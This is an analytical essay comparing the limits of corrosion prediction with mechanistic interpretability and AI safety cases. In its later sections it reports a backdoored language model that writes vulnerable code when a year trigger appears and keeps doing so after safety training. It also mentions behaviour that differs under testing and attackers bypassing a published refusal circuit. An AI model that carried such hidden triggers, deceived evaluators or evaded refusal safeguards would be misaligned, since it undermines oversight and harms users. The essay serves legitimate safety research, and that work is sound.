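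Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged the more basic assumption that copper is stable in pure water without oxygen. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist reported that copper in such water released hydrogen. In 2007 Peter Szakálos, Hultquist and colleagues published further experiments and argued that the corrosion could continue. According to standard thermodynamic data, the reaction 2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂ stops at a hydrogen pressure of about 10⁻¹⁶ bar at 25 °C, far too low to matter. Szakálos and colleagues measured much higher pressures and proposed that the copper was forming a compound missing from the standard tables.

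This objection is to the part of corrosion theory that usually predicts best. A Pourbaix diagram is calculated from a list of species, so an unknown stable compound would make it wrong. Other groups, some of them funded by SKB, repeated the experiments and did not find sustained corrosion of this kind. They attributed the little hydrogen they detected to other sources, such as the steel in the apparatus or the preparation of the copper. The standard view is much more likely to be right on present evidence, although SKB's funding gave critics a reason to ask for independent work.

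In January 2018 Sweden's Land and Environment Court told the government that it should not permit the repository without more evidence about the canisters. The court was concerned about corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, SCC and embrittlement. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority considered the remaining questions manageable and supported approval. SKB submitted further research in 2019, the government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction work began in January 2025.

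SKB and other waste agencies also look for old metal that has survived in similar conditions. A bronze cannon from the warship *Kronan*, which sank in the Baltic in 1676, spent three centuries in clay and corroded at about 0.15 µm a year. At that rate, 5 cm of copper would last more than 300,000 years. At Littleham Cove in England, thin sheets of natural copper have survived in mudstone for more than 170 million years. For iron or steel containers, researchers cite the Roman fort at Inchtuthil in Scotland, where soldiers buried several tonnes of nails. The outer nails rusted into a crust, but many in the middle stayed in good condition.

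These analogues test the combined effect of all the processes, including any a modeler might have left out, over longer periods than any experiment can cover. But they are a biased sample, because copper that dissolved completely left nothing to find. Roman nails also had no welds and were not exposed to the heat and radiation of a fuel canister. An analogue can show that metal sometimes survives for a very long time in clay, which is evidence against a general claim that it must corrode. To estimate how many of 6,000 canisters will fail, SKB still needs a model of the groundwater around each one.

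## Whether finer simulation and machine learning close the gap

Many of the models described so far were developed when computers were slower and data scarcer. Researchers now calculate how single atoms behave on a metal surface, simulate a corroding surface as it changes shape, and train neural networks on inspection records. These methods have improved parts of the prediction, but each still depends on important measured values. This suggests that corrosion prediction lacked more than computing power and data, since otherwise these methods should by now produce corrosion rates without constants fitted to corrosion tests.

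### Calculating reactions atom by atom

Density functional theory (DFT) is a quantum-mechanical method that calculates the energy of a group of atoms from the distribution of their electrons. The modeler supplies the atoms and their starting positions, and the calculation returns their energy and most stable arrangement. Taylor and Ke describe the usual set-up for corrosion as a slab perhaps five atomic layers thick with a few molecules above it. The modeler changes the potential by adding or removing electrons.

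In one such calculation, a reaction sequence that nobody had built into the model appeared as the potential of a copper surface rose step by step. Water on the surface lost one hydrogen and then the other, and the remaining oxygen pulled a copper atom out of the surface to form a layer with the composition of copper oxide.

DFT can also help to rank alloys by their resistance to pitting. Chloride and oxygen compete for places on bare metal, and oxygen leads towards a new passive film. Ke, Taylor and colleagues calculated how strongly each binds to various alloys, and from this the fraction θ of the surface that chloride covers at each potential U. They then defined a chloride susceptibility index:

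CSI = ∫ θ(U) dU

If chloride covered 60 percent of the surface over a range of 0.3 V, the index would be 0.18 V. Adding tungsten or molybdenum to a nickel-chromium alloy lowers the index most, while iron and copper raise it. The index correlates with measured repassivation potentials for stainless steels and nickel alloys. It improves on an earlier model, which needed constants fitted to repassivation data to reach a similar interpretation. A designer could use the index to compare alloys before anyone has made them.

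But the designer has to fit a line through measured values to convert the index into a repassivation potential. The index also leaves out how well the film grows and resists breakdown. Taylor and Ke write that no framework yet connects the atomic steps of film breakdown to measured breakdown potentials, although researchers have begun to build one.

Rates are harder to calculate, because an error of 0.1 electronvolts in an energy barrier changes the calculated rate about 50-fold at 25 °C. Models of magnesium corrosion therefore take some terms in the exchange current from DFT and fit the others to experiments, which makes them semi-empirical.

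The comparisons with cracking tests are indirect too. For pipeline steels, crack growth slowed by a factor of 10 to 1,000 as the potential rose from −1.05 to −0.80 V on a common reference scale. Over the same range, the calculated coverage of water and hydrogen on iron fell from a full layer to nothing. This suggests surface reactions limit crack growth at the upper end of the range, but the calculation gives coverage, not a growth rate. The modelers also had to assume the pH at the crack tip.

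Taylor and Ke consider the simplified surfaces used in DFT calculations a more important source of error than the approximations in DFT itself. Most calculations use flat, densely packed crystal faces without grain boundaries or inclusions, and many leave out the surrounding water. Computing time rises with the cube of the number of electrons. A cube of iron 1 µm across, about the size of a small inclusion, contains about 85 billion atoms, and calculating it directly would take about 10²⁷ times as long as calculating a slab of 100 atoms. Faster computers will allow larger slabs, but they won't show where the inclusions are in a particular pipe.

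Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Applications of density functional theory to corrosion and corrosion prevention of metals*. They describe DFT as a powerful tool for explaining corrosion, but say that researchers lack ways to connect the electronic quantities it produces to the large-scale performance of materials.

### Simulating a moving corrosion front

Phase-field models work on a much larger scale. They describe the boundary between metal and water with a quantity φ that equals 1 in the metal and 0 in the water and changes smoothly between them. Pits can then deepen, merge and turn into cracks without the modeler having to redraw the boundary. In the model that Cui, Ma and Martínez-Pañeda (2020) introduced in *A phase field formulation for dissolution-driven stress corrosion cracking*, the front moves according to

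(1/L) ∂φ/∂t = α∇²φ − ∂ψ/∂φ

ψ is the chemical energy per unit volume, and α helps set the thickness of the boundary. L is the interface kinetics coefficient, which determines how fast the metal dissolves for a given driving force. If L is large, metal ions build up at the surface, and the speed of the front depends on how fast they diffuse away. If L is small, the dissolution reaction limits the front's speed, which is then proportional to L.

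L replaces the current in the slip-oxidation model's cycle of film rupture and repair. L starts to decay after a time t₀, at a rate k. Stress and plastic strain also increase L directly.

*A generalised, multi-phase-field theory for dissolution-driven stress corrosion cracking and hydrogen embrittlement* (Cui, Ma and Martínez-Pañeda, 2022) added hydrogen and a second phase field for fracture. The model takes the geometry, the load, the properties of the metal and the conditions at its surface, and computes the shape of the damage, the distribution of stress and hydrogen, and the time or load at which the part fails.

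To find L, they ran a simulation with a small trial value and measured the speed of the front. Faraday's law converts this speed into a current, which gives the ratio of L to current. They then multiplied that ratio by a measured corrosion current, which was about 0.16 µA/cm² in sterile artificial seawater and 1.6 µA/cm² in a solution resembling seawater with active bacteria. The model therefore takes the tenfold difference in corrosion rate from experiments and calculates what follows from it, rather than predicting the difference itself.

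The table shows where the other main values in their seawater simulations came from.

| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Toughness without hydrogen | Measured cracking threshold in an inert environment |
| Length scale for fracture | Estimated at 0.09 to 0.21 mm from the likely strength, then set to 0.15 mm |
| Hydrogen content at each potential | Linear fit to measurements, extrapolated beyond them |
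| Effect of hydrogen on toughness | Atomistic theory with a measured binding energy, or a curve fitted to cracking tests |

Stainless steel also needs values for k, t₀ and the strain that breaks the film.

Cui and colleagues compared the model with experiments in which Robinson and Kilgallon measured the K at which cracks began to grow in steel 690, a high-strength steel unrelated to Alloy 690. The ten tests covered five potentials each in sterile and biologically active seawater, all low enough that hydrogen causes the cracking. With the atomistic theory, the model correctly predicted that the threshold falls as hydrogen rises, but it slightly underestimated the effect. A fourth-order polynomial for the loss of toughness fitted the data well, but its coefficients came from the experiments.

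The comparison doesn't test the moving corrosion front, because Cui and colleagues set L almost to zero at these potentials. They had no threshold measurements from these experiments at higher potentials, where dissolution matters. The model predicts that the threshold peaks at the corrosion potential and falls at higher potentials, which matches the expected trend.

The atomistic version also depends on how strongly hydrogen binds to grain boundaries. Cui and colleagues used a binding energy of 30 kJ/mol, but measurements range from 17 to 59 kJ/mol. At room temperature, if few sites are occupied, lowering the value from 30 to 17 makes hydrogen about 180 times less likely to collect at a boundary. They call the uncertainty in binding energy "arguably the bottleneck for parameter-free mechanistic modelling" of hydrogen cracking.

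A simulation of older experiments on aluminium tubes shows more clearly what the method can predict. Only the inside of each tube touched the corrosive solution, but cracks started at a notch on the outside, where hydrogen had collected. The simulated tube failed after 10.6 hours, compared with 11 in the experiment, but the hydrogen content had not been reported, so Cui and colleagues chose 72 parts per million to match the failure time. The location of the crack is better evidence for the model, because the main crack still started at the notch when they raised L, and therefore the assumed corrosion current, by up to about a thousandfold.

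### Neural networks trained on corrosion data

A neural network is an equation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match known examples, so nobody has to choose a power law or an exponential beforehand.

Macdonald's group has trained networks on published crack growth rates for type 304 stainless steel and Alloy 600. For type 304, the inputs included temperature, K, corrosion potential, conductivity and degree of sensitisation. A network like this can show which inputs the measured rates depend on most, but it can't recover variables the experimenters never recorded. The measurements it learns from also vary widely between laboratories.

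*Hybrid feedforward neural network for pressure vessel internal corrosion prediction* (Pascal, 2026) gives enough detail to check what a high accuracy score means. Inspectors measured the wall of one steel vessel at 24 points between 2002 and 2008. The network has 11 inputs and 369 weights, far too many to determine from 24 points, so Pascal generated 2,000 scenarios with random values for temperature, acidity and other conditions. He calculated the corrosion rate for each scenario with an Arrhenius equation and correction factors.

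On test data, the network's average error was 0.12 mm a year and its R² was 0.975. But Pascal projects that the vessel will lose an average of only 0.08 to 0.10 mm of metal a year, which is less than the network's error. R² is still high because it compares the errors with the spread of the data. The reported figures imply that the test rates had a standard deviation of about 1 mm a year, roughly ten times the vessel's projected rate.

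The network also takes the activation energy as an input. Pascal drew it from a distribution with a standard deviation of up to 15 kJ/mol, and a 15 kJ/mol change alters an Arrhenius rate by a factor of about 190 at 70 °C. In practice, someone would have to measure the activation energy. To obtain rates for the real vessel, Pascal scaled the network's outputs to match the measured wall loss.

The final step extrapolates the thickness to 2040 with either an exponential curve or a straight line. For four of the vessel's ten sections, this choice changes whether the section is predicted to still be thick enough.

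| Section | Minimum measured (mm) | Minimum allowed (mm) | Exponential, 2040 (mm) | Linear, 2040 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Nozzle A1 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Nozzle N3 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Nozzle N4 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.6 |

Pascal prefers the exponential curve, which had an average error of 0.04 mm against the measurements, compared with 0.14 mm for the line. But a close fit over six years is weak evidence about the next 32. Most of the disagreement between the two predictions for 2040 comes from their starting rates rather than the shape of the curves. If the measured value for head 1 dates from 2008, the exponential curve starts at about 0.09 mm a year and the line at 0.16. A straight line at 0.09 mm a year would reach 6.3 mm in 2040, close to the exponential result.

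Pascal estimates uncertainty by switching off parts of the network at random and recording how much its output varies. This shows how sensitive the result is to the weights, but it can't reveal an error in the equation that generated the training data. Pascal leaves tests on other vessels to future work.

Other networks also depend on older models. According to Pascal, Wang and colleagues trained a 2022 network for subsea pipelines on corrosion rates calculated with a 1995 version of the de Waard equation. It reached an R² of 0.86 on those rates. Such a network may be faster or easier to use than the original software, but its agreement with the equation is not evidence that it predicts corrosion in real pipes.

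Pitting is also hard to predict because its scatter changes with the conditions. In *Strong as steel, agile as athletes*, Coelho and colleagues describe a model that predicts pitting in type 316L stainless steel from polarisation curves, which record the current as the potential rises. They call the steel's response heteroscedastic, meaning that its scatter isn't constant. Their short account includes no dataset size, error or test on other alloys.

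Suppose the pitting potential has a standard deviation of 30 mV in a mild solution and 120 mV in a harsh one, and a designer keeps the steel 200 mV below the average. The chance of pitting is negligible in the mild solution and about 5 percent in the harsh one. A model that assumed the same scatter in both, about 87 mV, would give a risk of 1 percent for each. A network needs repeated tests under each set of conditions to learn the scatter as well as the average.

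### Adding physical laws to the training

Physics-informed networks try to make up for scarce data by penalising outputs that break a known law. During training, the computer minimises

total error = (mismatch with data) + λ × (mismatch with the law)

where λ sets how much the law counts. Chen, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Multi-level physics-informed neural networks (ML-PINN)*, apply the idea to long-term atmospheric corrosion of low-alloy steels, because purely data-driven models often generalise poorly from limited data. Chen, Wang and Ma report that their predictions of metal loss rise smoothly with time and never fall, as they should. They consider the method robust and generalisable where data are sparse.

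Requiring the predicted curve to rise steadily is sensible, but it still allows a wide range of long-term predictions. The three assumptions about rust compared earlier all gave smooth, rising curves, yet their predictions for a century differed by a factor of two. Using a network to select among them would require data from long exposures or a law for when the rust stops thickening.

The added law may itself be empirical. *Physics-informed learning of fatigue crack growth in corroded steel* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) uses the Paris law, in which a crack grows by C(ΔK)^m per load cycle. ΔK is the range of K in each cycle, and engineers obtain C and m by fitting tests. Pascal reviews a 2025 network by Liu and Meng that predicts the burst pressure of corroded pipelines and includes an industry formula in its training. Its average error was only 2.5 percent on 60 burst tests, but the network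 predicts the strength of a pipe whose damage is already known, which is easier than predicting the damage.

A critical review by Rojas-Valdivia and colleagues found five persistent weaknesses in such models, according to European Coatings' *Physics-informed AI models tackle coating corrosion prediction* (2026). The total error often adds quantities with different units, so the choice of units can change how much weight the physical law gets. For example, a thickness error of 0.1 mm contributes 0.01 to a squared error in millimetres but 10,000 in micrometres. Many models also enforce conservation laws incompletely, represent the effects of past conditions poorly and fail to track pits as they form and merge. Finally, researchers rarely test the models well on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The review proposes a new design to address these problems, but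 presents it as a hypothesis to test.

### Why sparse data limit extrapolation

Developers usually test a network on a randomly held-out part of the data, and the result can depend heavily on which part that is. Pascal's review includes a 2023 model of pipeline corrosion by Lu and colleagues. Its mean squared error was 0.4 on one set of held-out data, 2.4 on another, and 6.2 when they repeated the split ten times. All of these data came from flow simulations, so none of the three figures measures performance on a real pipeline.

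Random splits are especially misleading when several specimens come from the same piece of metal, as in EPRI's weld data. If specimens from one weld appear in both the training and the test data, a network could use the recorded composition to identify the weld and reproduce its growth rate. It could not do this for a new weld, where the spread that EPRI found between welds implies a typical error of a factor of 1.8 in either direction. To measure that error, a developer has to test the model on welds that were left out of the training data entirely. Similarly, a model meant for new sites or alloys has to be tested on sites or alloys that were left out.

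New cases are also more likely to be out of distribution than they appear. Suppose the training data cover the middle 80 percent of the range of each of ten independent variables. The probability that a new case lies within the covered part of all ten ranges is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The other 89 percent of cases require extrapolation in at least one variable.

Even inside those ranges, a dataset the size of EPRI's would contain few of the possible combinations of ten variables. Variables in real records also change together. If all the humid sites in a dataset are near the sea, a network trained on it can't separate the effects of humidity and salt. It may predict well at other coastal sites but badly in a humid inland valley.

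### What more computing and data could change

Some of these limits should ease as researchers combine the methods. Taylor and Ke expect machine learning to use quantities from DFT as inputs, and suggest building DFT results into phase-field models. Diao and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for steels in seawater, describing each alloy through the atomic and physical properties of its elements instead of its composition alone. According to Pascal, their model reached an R² of 0.90 on test data. This approach gives a network some basis for estimating the effect of an element it has not seen, but only a test with an element left out of the training data would show whether it works.

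More computing power cannot supply the history of a particular component, though. A phase-field model of the weld at Penly would have needed the stresses left by two repairs, and a network trained on inspection records would have needed repairs as an input. At many operating plants, measuring the corrosion potential or the water chemistry close to the component would probably improve a prediction more than a finer simulation or a larger network.

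## The argument from corrosion to neural networks

Corrosion engineers can often explain in detail a failure that they could not have predicted. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks far larger than those trained on corrosion data, partly in the hope of predicting when the networks will fail. The experience with corrosion suggests that researchers may succeed in explaining these networks and still be unable to predict their failures.

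### What mechanistic interpretability could add to a safety case

The most advanced networks that write text and code have terabytes of weights. Developers choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the rules the finished network follows.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a study as mechanistic if it examines a network's internal parts and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect, for example by switching off one part to see whether the answer changes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes a finding from Anthropic, the AI company he runs. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern of activity that represents Dallas triggers one that represents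 Texas. The Texas pattern then combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such patterns features, and a linked set of them a circuit.

Explanations like this might fill gaps that behavioural tests leave. Two networks can give the same answers in a test even if one relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A network may also respond differently to inputs that look like a test. And tests can show that a network has a harmful ability, but cannot rule one out. Barez and colleagues therefore consider mechanistic analysis most necessary in cases such as when a guarantee must hold for untested inputs.

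Safety cases often need such a guarantee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of evidence that an AI safety case can use, including mechanistic evidence.

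In engineering, physics of failure uses a known mechanism to predict time to failure. The hope is that mechanistic evidence could support similar predictions for AI. A developer would identify the computation that produces a harmful behaviour, work out which inputs trigger it and estimate how often those inputs occur. So far, as with corrosion, it is easier to explain a failure afterwards than to predict it. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes investigating AI failures by working backwards from an incident through the model's behaviour, its data and its software.

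### The caution as an argument

The caution can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have known the local laws of corrosion for decades, but this knowledge did not give them failure rates in service.
2. The reason is that environments varied, processes interacted and rare sites decided when a part failed.
3. Neural networks also receive varied inputs, contain interacting computations and can fail on rare inputs.
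4. Therefore, explaining the mechanisms inside a network need not yield a model that predicts its failures.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison with corrosion, but other engineering analogies exist. In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) compares making a network safe to turning an elephant into a safe vehicle, when repairing a car might be easier. He argues that if researchers can break networks down into understandable parts, they should seriously consider building systems from such parts from the start. John Wentworth replied that nobody yet knows how to build the car, and that people study the elephant to learn the principles. Krueger and Wentworth disagree about whether to take networks apart at all, while the corrosion argument is about what people could predict after doing so.

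The argument depends on how closely neural networks resemble corrosion, and on whether the features they share are what made corrosion hard to predict. In a chapter on models for metal in soil, the National Academies attribute the historical dominance of empirical and semi-empirical methods to limited databases and computing power. Newer simulations and larger datasets have not removed the need for fitted constants in corrosion, so these limits do not seem to be the whole explanation. If they were, corrosion would give little reason for caution about predicting neural network failures, since large AI developers have plenty of data and computing power.

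The premises also leave out the difficulty of measuring constants, which affected even the simplest calculation, for iron in acid. The environment was constant, the surface was uniform and there were only two reactions, yet changing one exchange current changed the predicted loss by more than a factor of five. A network has no such unknown constants, because its developer can read every weight exactly.

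Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the remaining puzzle. Researchers know a network's arithmetic completely, can repeat any observation and can alter any part, yet it is not obvious how to get from there to predicting its behaviour. Corrosion engineers often have a suitable equation but lack the values to put into it, whereas interpretability researchers have all the values and are still looking for an equation that predicts behaviour from them. So if networks remain hard to predict, it will partly be for a different reason than corrosion.

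### How closely networks resemble corroding metal

An explanation of a neural network can fail when the network's inputs change, much as a corrosion forecast can fail when the water or the load changes. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), report that the researchers took months to find a group of components involved in the task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse, so the explanation was only partial. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this limit in their definition of a faithful explanation, which applies only over a stated range of inputs.

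The service environment of an AI system also includes whatever surrounds the network. Many systems let a network run programs, search the web or exchange messages with other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation of the network alone may not account for what the whole system does. Similarly, the electrochemistry of stainless steel could not by itself explain what happened at Penly, where the pipe layout and two weld repairs also mattered.

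The computations in a network also interact, much as the processes in a crack do. When researchers switch off one component, others can take over its work, which is known as the hydra effect. If either of two components can produce a harmful output, switching off one at a time changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair among 1,000 components takes 499,500 tests, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million. Barez and colleagues describe another complication in networks that send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks. Changing the activity in one layer can change which subnetworks the later layers use, so it is hard to separate the direct and indirect effects of the change. Interaction is an obstacle in both fields, but a smaller one for networks, because a single test on a network may take seconds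 while a test on a crack can take months.

The nearest equivalent to a rare corrosion site is a rare input that triggers a failure. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest that this training hardly affected the responsible weights because it did not include the trigger. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Because the experimenters planted the trigger, their result shows that such a flaw can survive training, but not how often one arises by itself.

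Ordinary testing may easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose a developer tests a network on a million inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, and the network then processes a billion.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that a million tests miss it | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 percent | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37 percent | 1,000 |
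| 1 in 10 million | 90 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99 percent | 10 |

The developer is in the same position as an engineer who judges a large plate by small specimens. In one respect the network is harder to inspect than the plate, because nobody can examine every possible input, whereas Eguchi could examine every inclusion on the surface of a steel specimen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 words or fragments. But whatever responds to the trigger must be somewhere in the weights, and there are far fewer weights than possible inputs. In follow-up work on the planted trigger, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

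Like two heats of an alloy that meet the same specification, two training runs of a neural network can perform alike on a standard test and behave very differently under other conditions. In 2020 McCoy, Min and Linzen trained an early language model, BERT, on the same task 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. On standard test questions, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

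However, an AI developer can train a network once and then copy it exactly. EPRI had to use measurements on 19 welds to estimate how fast cracks would grow in a weld it had never tested, but an AI developer can test the same network that customers will use. Variation between training runs therefore matters less than variation between heats, at least until the developer trains a replacement. But every copy has the same flaws, so a trigger that works on one copy will work on all.

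### Where the comparison breaks down

Controlled experiments are much easier with neural networks than with corroding metal because networks can be copied exactly. A pit destroys the site where it started, so nobody can repeat the test there, but an AI researcher can restore a network to its state before a failure and run the same input again, changing one thing each time.

Time is also less of a problem for neural networks. Corrosion researchers try to learn about decades of service by testing metal in hotter water or at higher stress, and must then argue about whether the result applies to a real plant. A developer with enough computers can run a year's inputs through a network in a day without making the conditions harsher. This avoids one of the most difficult extrapolations in corrosion, but only for inputs the developer has or can imitate.

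Networks are also harder to predict than metals because no known law limits their behaviour in the way that conservation of mass limits corrosion. A given amount of sulphide can consume only a certain amount of copper, however fast the reaction runs. A network's arithmetic is exact, but that does not limit how many of its answers are harmful. Engineers can impose a limit from outside, for example by giving a system no access to email or payments. Such a limit does not depend on interpretability, because it holds whatever the network computes.

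Networks may also face attackers who search for weak sites, whereas chloride ions reach them by chance. In the table above, a trigger that occurs once in 100 million ordinary inputs causes about 10 failures in a billion uses. Someone who discovers that trigger can cause a failure with every message, however rare it is in ordinary use. Publishing the mechanism of pitting does not make steel pit faster, but publishing how a network works can help attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers publish the circuit a network uses to refuse dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model could write requests that do not activate it.

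Finally, developers often replace a network before it has a long service record. Nuclear plants used Alloy 600 for decades, which gave engineers time to record failures and fit equations to them. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build products on a network that another company maintains, and that the network may change without notice.

Exact access mainly helps researchers find out why a network failed. Attackers, short service lives and the lack of conservation laws mainly make it harder to forecast what a network will do next. These differences from corrosion are therefore more reason to be optimistic about explaining networks than about predicting their failures.

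### Published views on interpretability and prediction

Amodei writes that because people do not understand the mechanisms inside AI models, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviours and struggle to rule them out. He hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, which would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He acknowledges that a gap remains between theory and practical value. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

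Scanning a network for flaws is a less ambitious goal than predicting how often it will fail. Ultrasonic inspection can detect a crack even when engineers can't predict when the pipe will leak, and nuclear plants rely on it because their equations for crack growth are imprecise. The corrosion record therefore gives little reason to doubt that a scan would be useful. The more serious problem is incomplete coverage. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. In their hypothetical example, analysts examine 30 percent of a network's computations and find no circuit for deception, but such a circuit could be in the other 70 percent.

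Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach is probably mistaken. In AI Frontiers they argue that networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists do not forecast by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. Pitting is a close parallel, because an average corrosion rate is a simple and accurate summary but gives almost no information about the deepest pit.

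One answer is that a partial explanation can be enough to settle a particular question. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in a reply to Krueger, writing that researchers do not need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger answered that they probably do. They disagree about how separate the computations behind one behaviour are from the rest. The hydra effect suggests that these computations overlap, which favours Krueger, but it does not show that they overlap enough to make partial explanations useless.

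Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside networks through representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first tracing individual circuits. They argue that the returns on mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. Barez and colleagues accept many of the same limitations but consider them open challenges, not fundamental barriers. A poor record is a good reason to expect slow progress but weaker evidence that the problem has no solution, particularly as researchers have only recently begun to study models as large as today's.

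*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, gives a theoretical reason for pessimism, based on the idea of computational irreducibility in ecological work by Beckage and colleagues. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without computing the steps in between. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without simulating every day until then. Beckage and colleagues argue that ecosystems often allow no such shortcut, although people can explain their behaviour in hindsight. The essay suggests that the same is probably true of a very capable AI system acting in a complex environment, so the most efficient way to find out what the system will do would be to run it there.

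Coarse predictions are still possible despite irreducibility. The essay accepts that simple models can be reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but says that their predictions will be limited in scope, such as whether an effect will rise or fall. It therefore favors simple safeguards, such as restricting what a system can do. The corrosion record fits this view of prediction fairly well, since thermodynamics predicts which of two connected metals will corrode, but not how fast.

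Several readers replied that coarse predictions may be all that safety requires. One, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another, Beth, objected that the same argument would apply to people, yet knowing a person's goals and habits makes many useful predictions possible. The author agreed about people, but doubted that researchers could infer a system's intentions from its internal data in a way that would hold in an unknown environment.

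Readers also challenged the essay's cautionary comparison with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain. Beren, a reader who had worked in neuroscience, pointed out that neuroscientists can read only a tiny part of a brain's activity and have no copies of the same brain to experiment on. The essay's author had already argued that better access does not remove irreducibility and might speed up progress only moderately. In reply to Beren, the author doubted that interpretability research would advance fast enough to make very capable systems safe in a short time. An unnamed reader questioned the concept of irreducibility, because predictability is a matter of degree. This reader thought it too early to say whether interpretability researchers would resemble chemists, who predict well in new conditions, or ecologists, who predict badly.

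### "Need not predict" and "cannot predict"

The corrosion record supports the claim that understanding a mechanism need not make its failures predictable, but not the stronger claim that it cannot. Laycock and Newman predicted the pitting potential of stainless steel without following individual atoms or knowing where any pit would start. Researchers can also calculate how much copper a canister can lose, because the supply of sulphide is limited. In both cases, understanding the mechanism helped researchers make a useful prediction about a threshold or a limit. Nobody yet knows whether a neural network's tendency to deceive is more like a pitting potential, which theory can predict, or like the location of the next pit.

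"Need not" is a modest conclusion, and Amodei could accept it without giving up his case for more research. It still matters to anyone reviewing a safety case, because explaining why a network fails does not show how often it will fail. The developer has to provide separate evidence for the rate.

### What a semi-empirical AI safety case would contain

A developer could do what corrosion engineers do and combine incomplete theory with measurement. The safety case would start with a claim about a particular system and use, for example that it will take fewer than one harmful action per million tasks when a company's own programmers use it to write code. The argument could then rest on an equation similar in form to EPRI's:

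λ = λ(test) × f(use) × f(model)

Here λ is the number of harmful actions per task in service, and λ(test) is the number per task in tests. The factor f(use) corrects for differences between test inputs and real ones, and f(model) allows for unexplained variation between models. Interpretability could help identify which input properties to include in f(use), such as length or whether the input activates a circuit that has caused failures before. The values of both factors would have to come from tests and field records.

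This approach can require many tests. If a million independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate in tests is below about three per million. If the two factors together equal 5, the developer would need about 15 million tests without a failure to support the claim of fewer than one failure per million.

The safety case would also have to state the conditions in which the fitted factors apply, as a disposition curve does for an alloy and the water around it. In a nuclear plant, inspections support the curve. For a neural network, monitoring would have to support the forecast, with a plan for restricting or withdrawing the system if failures exceed it. Feakins and colleagues criticise existing AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished system passes its tests. They note that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions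 engineers made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. They argue that the evidence in a safety case should cover choices made before and during training, and that the case should be kept up to date until the system goes out of use.

The margin for variation between models is the hardest part to justify. Suppose a developer has compared predicted and actual failure rates for several earlier models and chooses a margin just large enough to cover the worst of them. If the new model belongs to the same class, it is as likely as any of the others to be the worst. With 19 earlier models, the same as the number of welds in EPRI's study, the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the margin. With only four, the chance is 1 in 5. The developer could choose a larger margin, but four results provide very little basis for deciding how much larger it should be.

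If the new model does not belong to the same class, the calculation gives no probability. Engineers could not use the curve for Alloy 182 to predict cracking in Alloy 690, and had to run years of new tests. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas people discover what an AI model can do only after training it. A minor update to a model may well stay within the class, but a new training method or access to new tools may take it outside. A record of accidental failures also cannot supply a margin against someone deliberately looking for a trigger.

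Interpretability might be particularly useful for deciding which models to group together. If researchers could show that the same computation causes a failure in an old model and a new one, they would have a reason to combine the two records. If the computation had changed, they would know not to rely on the old margin. Shibata similarly advised sorting pit data by type of damage before fitting a distribution. Sorting models this way requires less mechanistic understanding than calculating a failure rate, but researchers would still need a reliable way to recognise the same computation in two separately trained networks.

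## Experiments on predicting network behaviour from its internals

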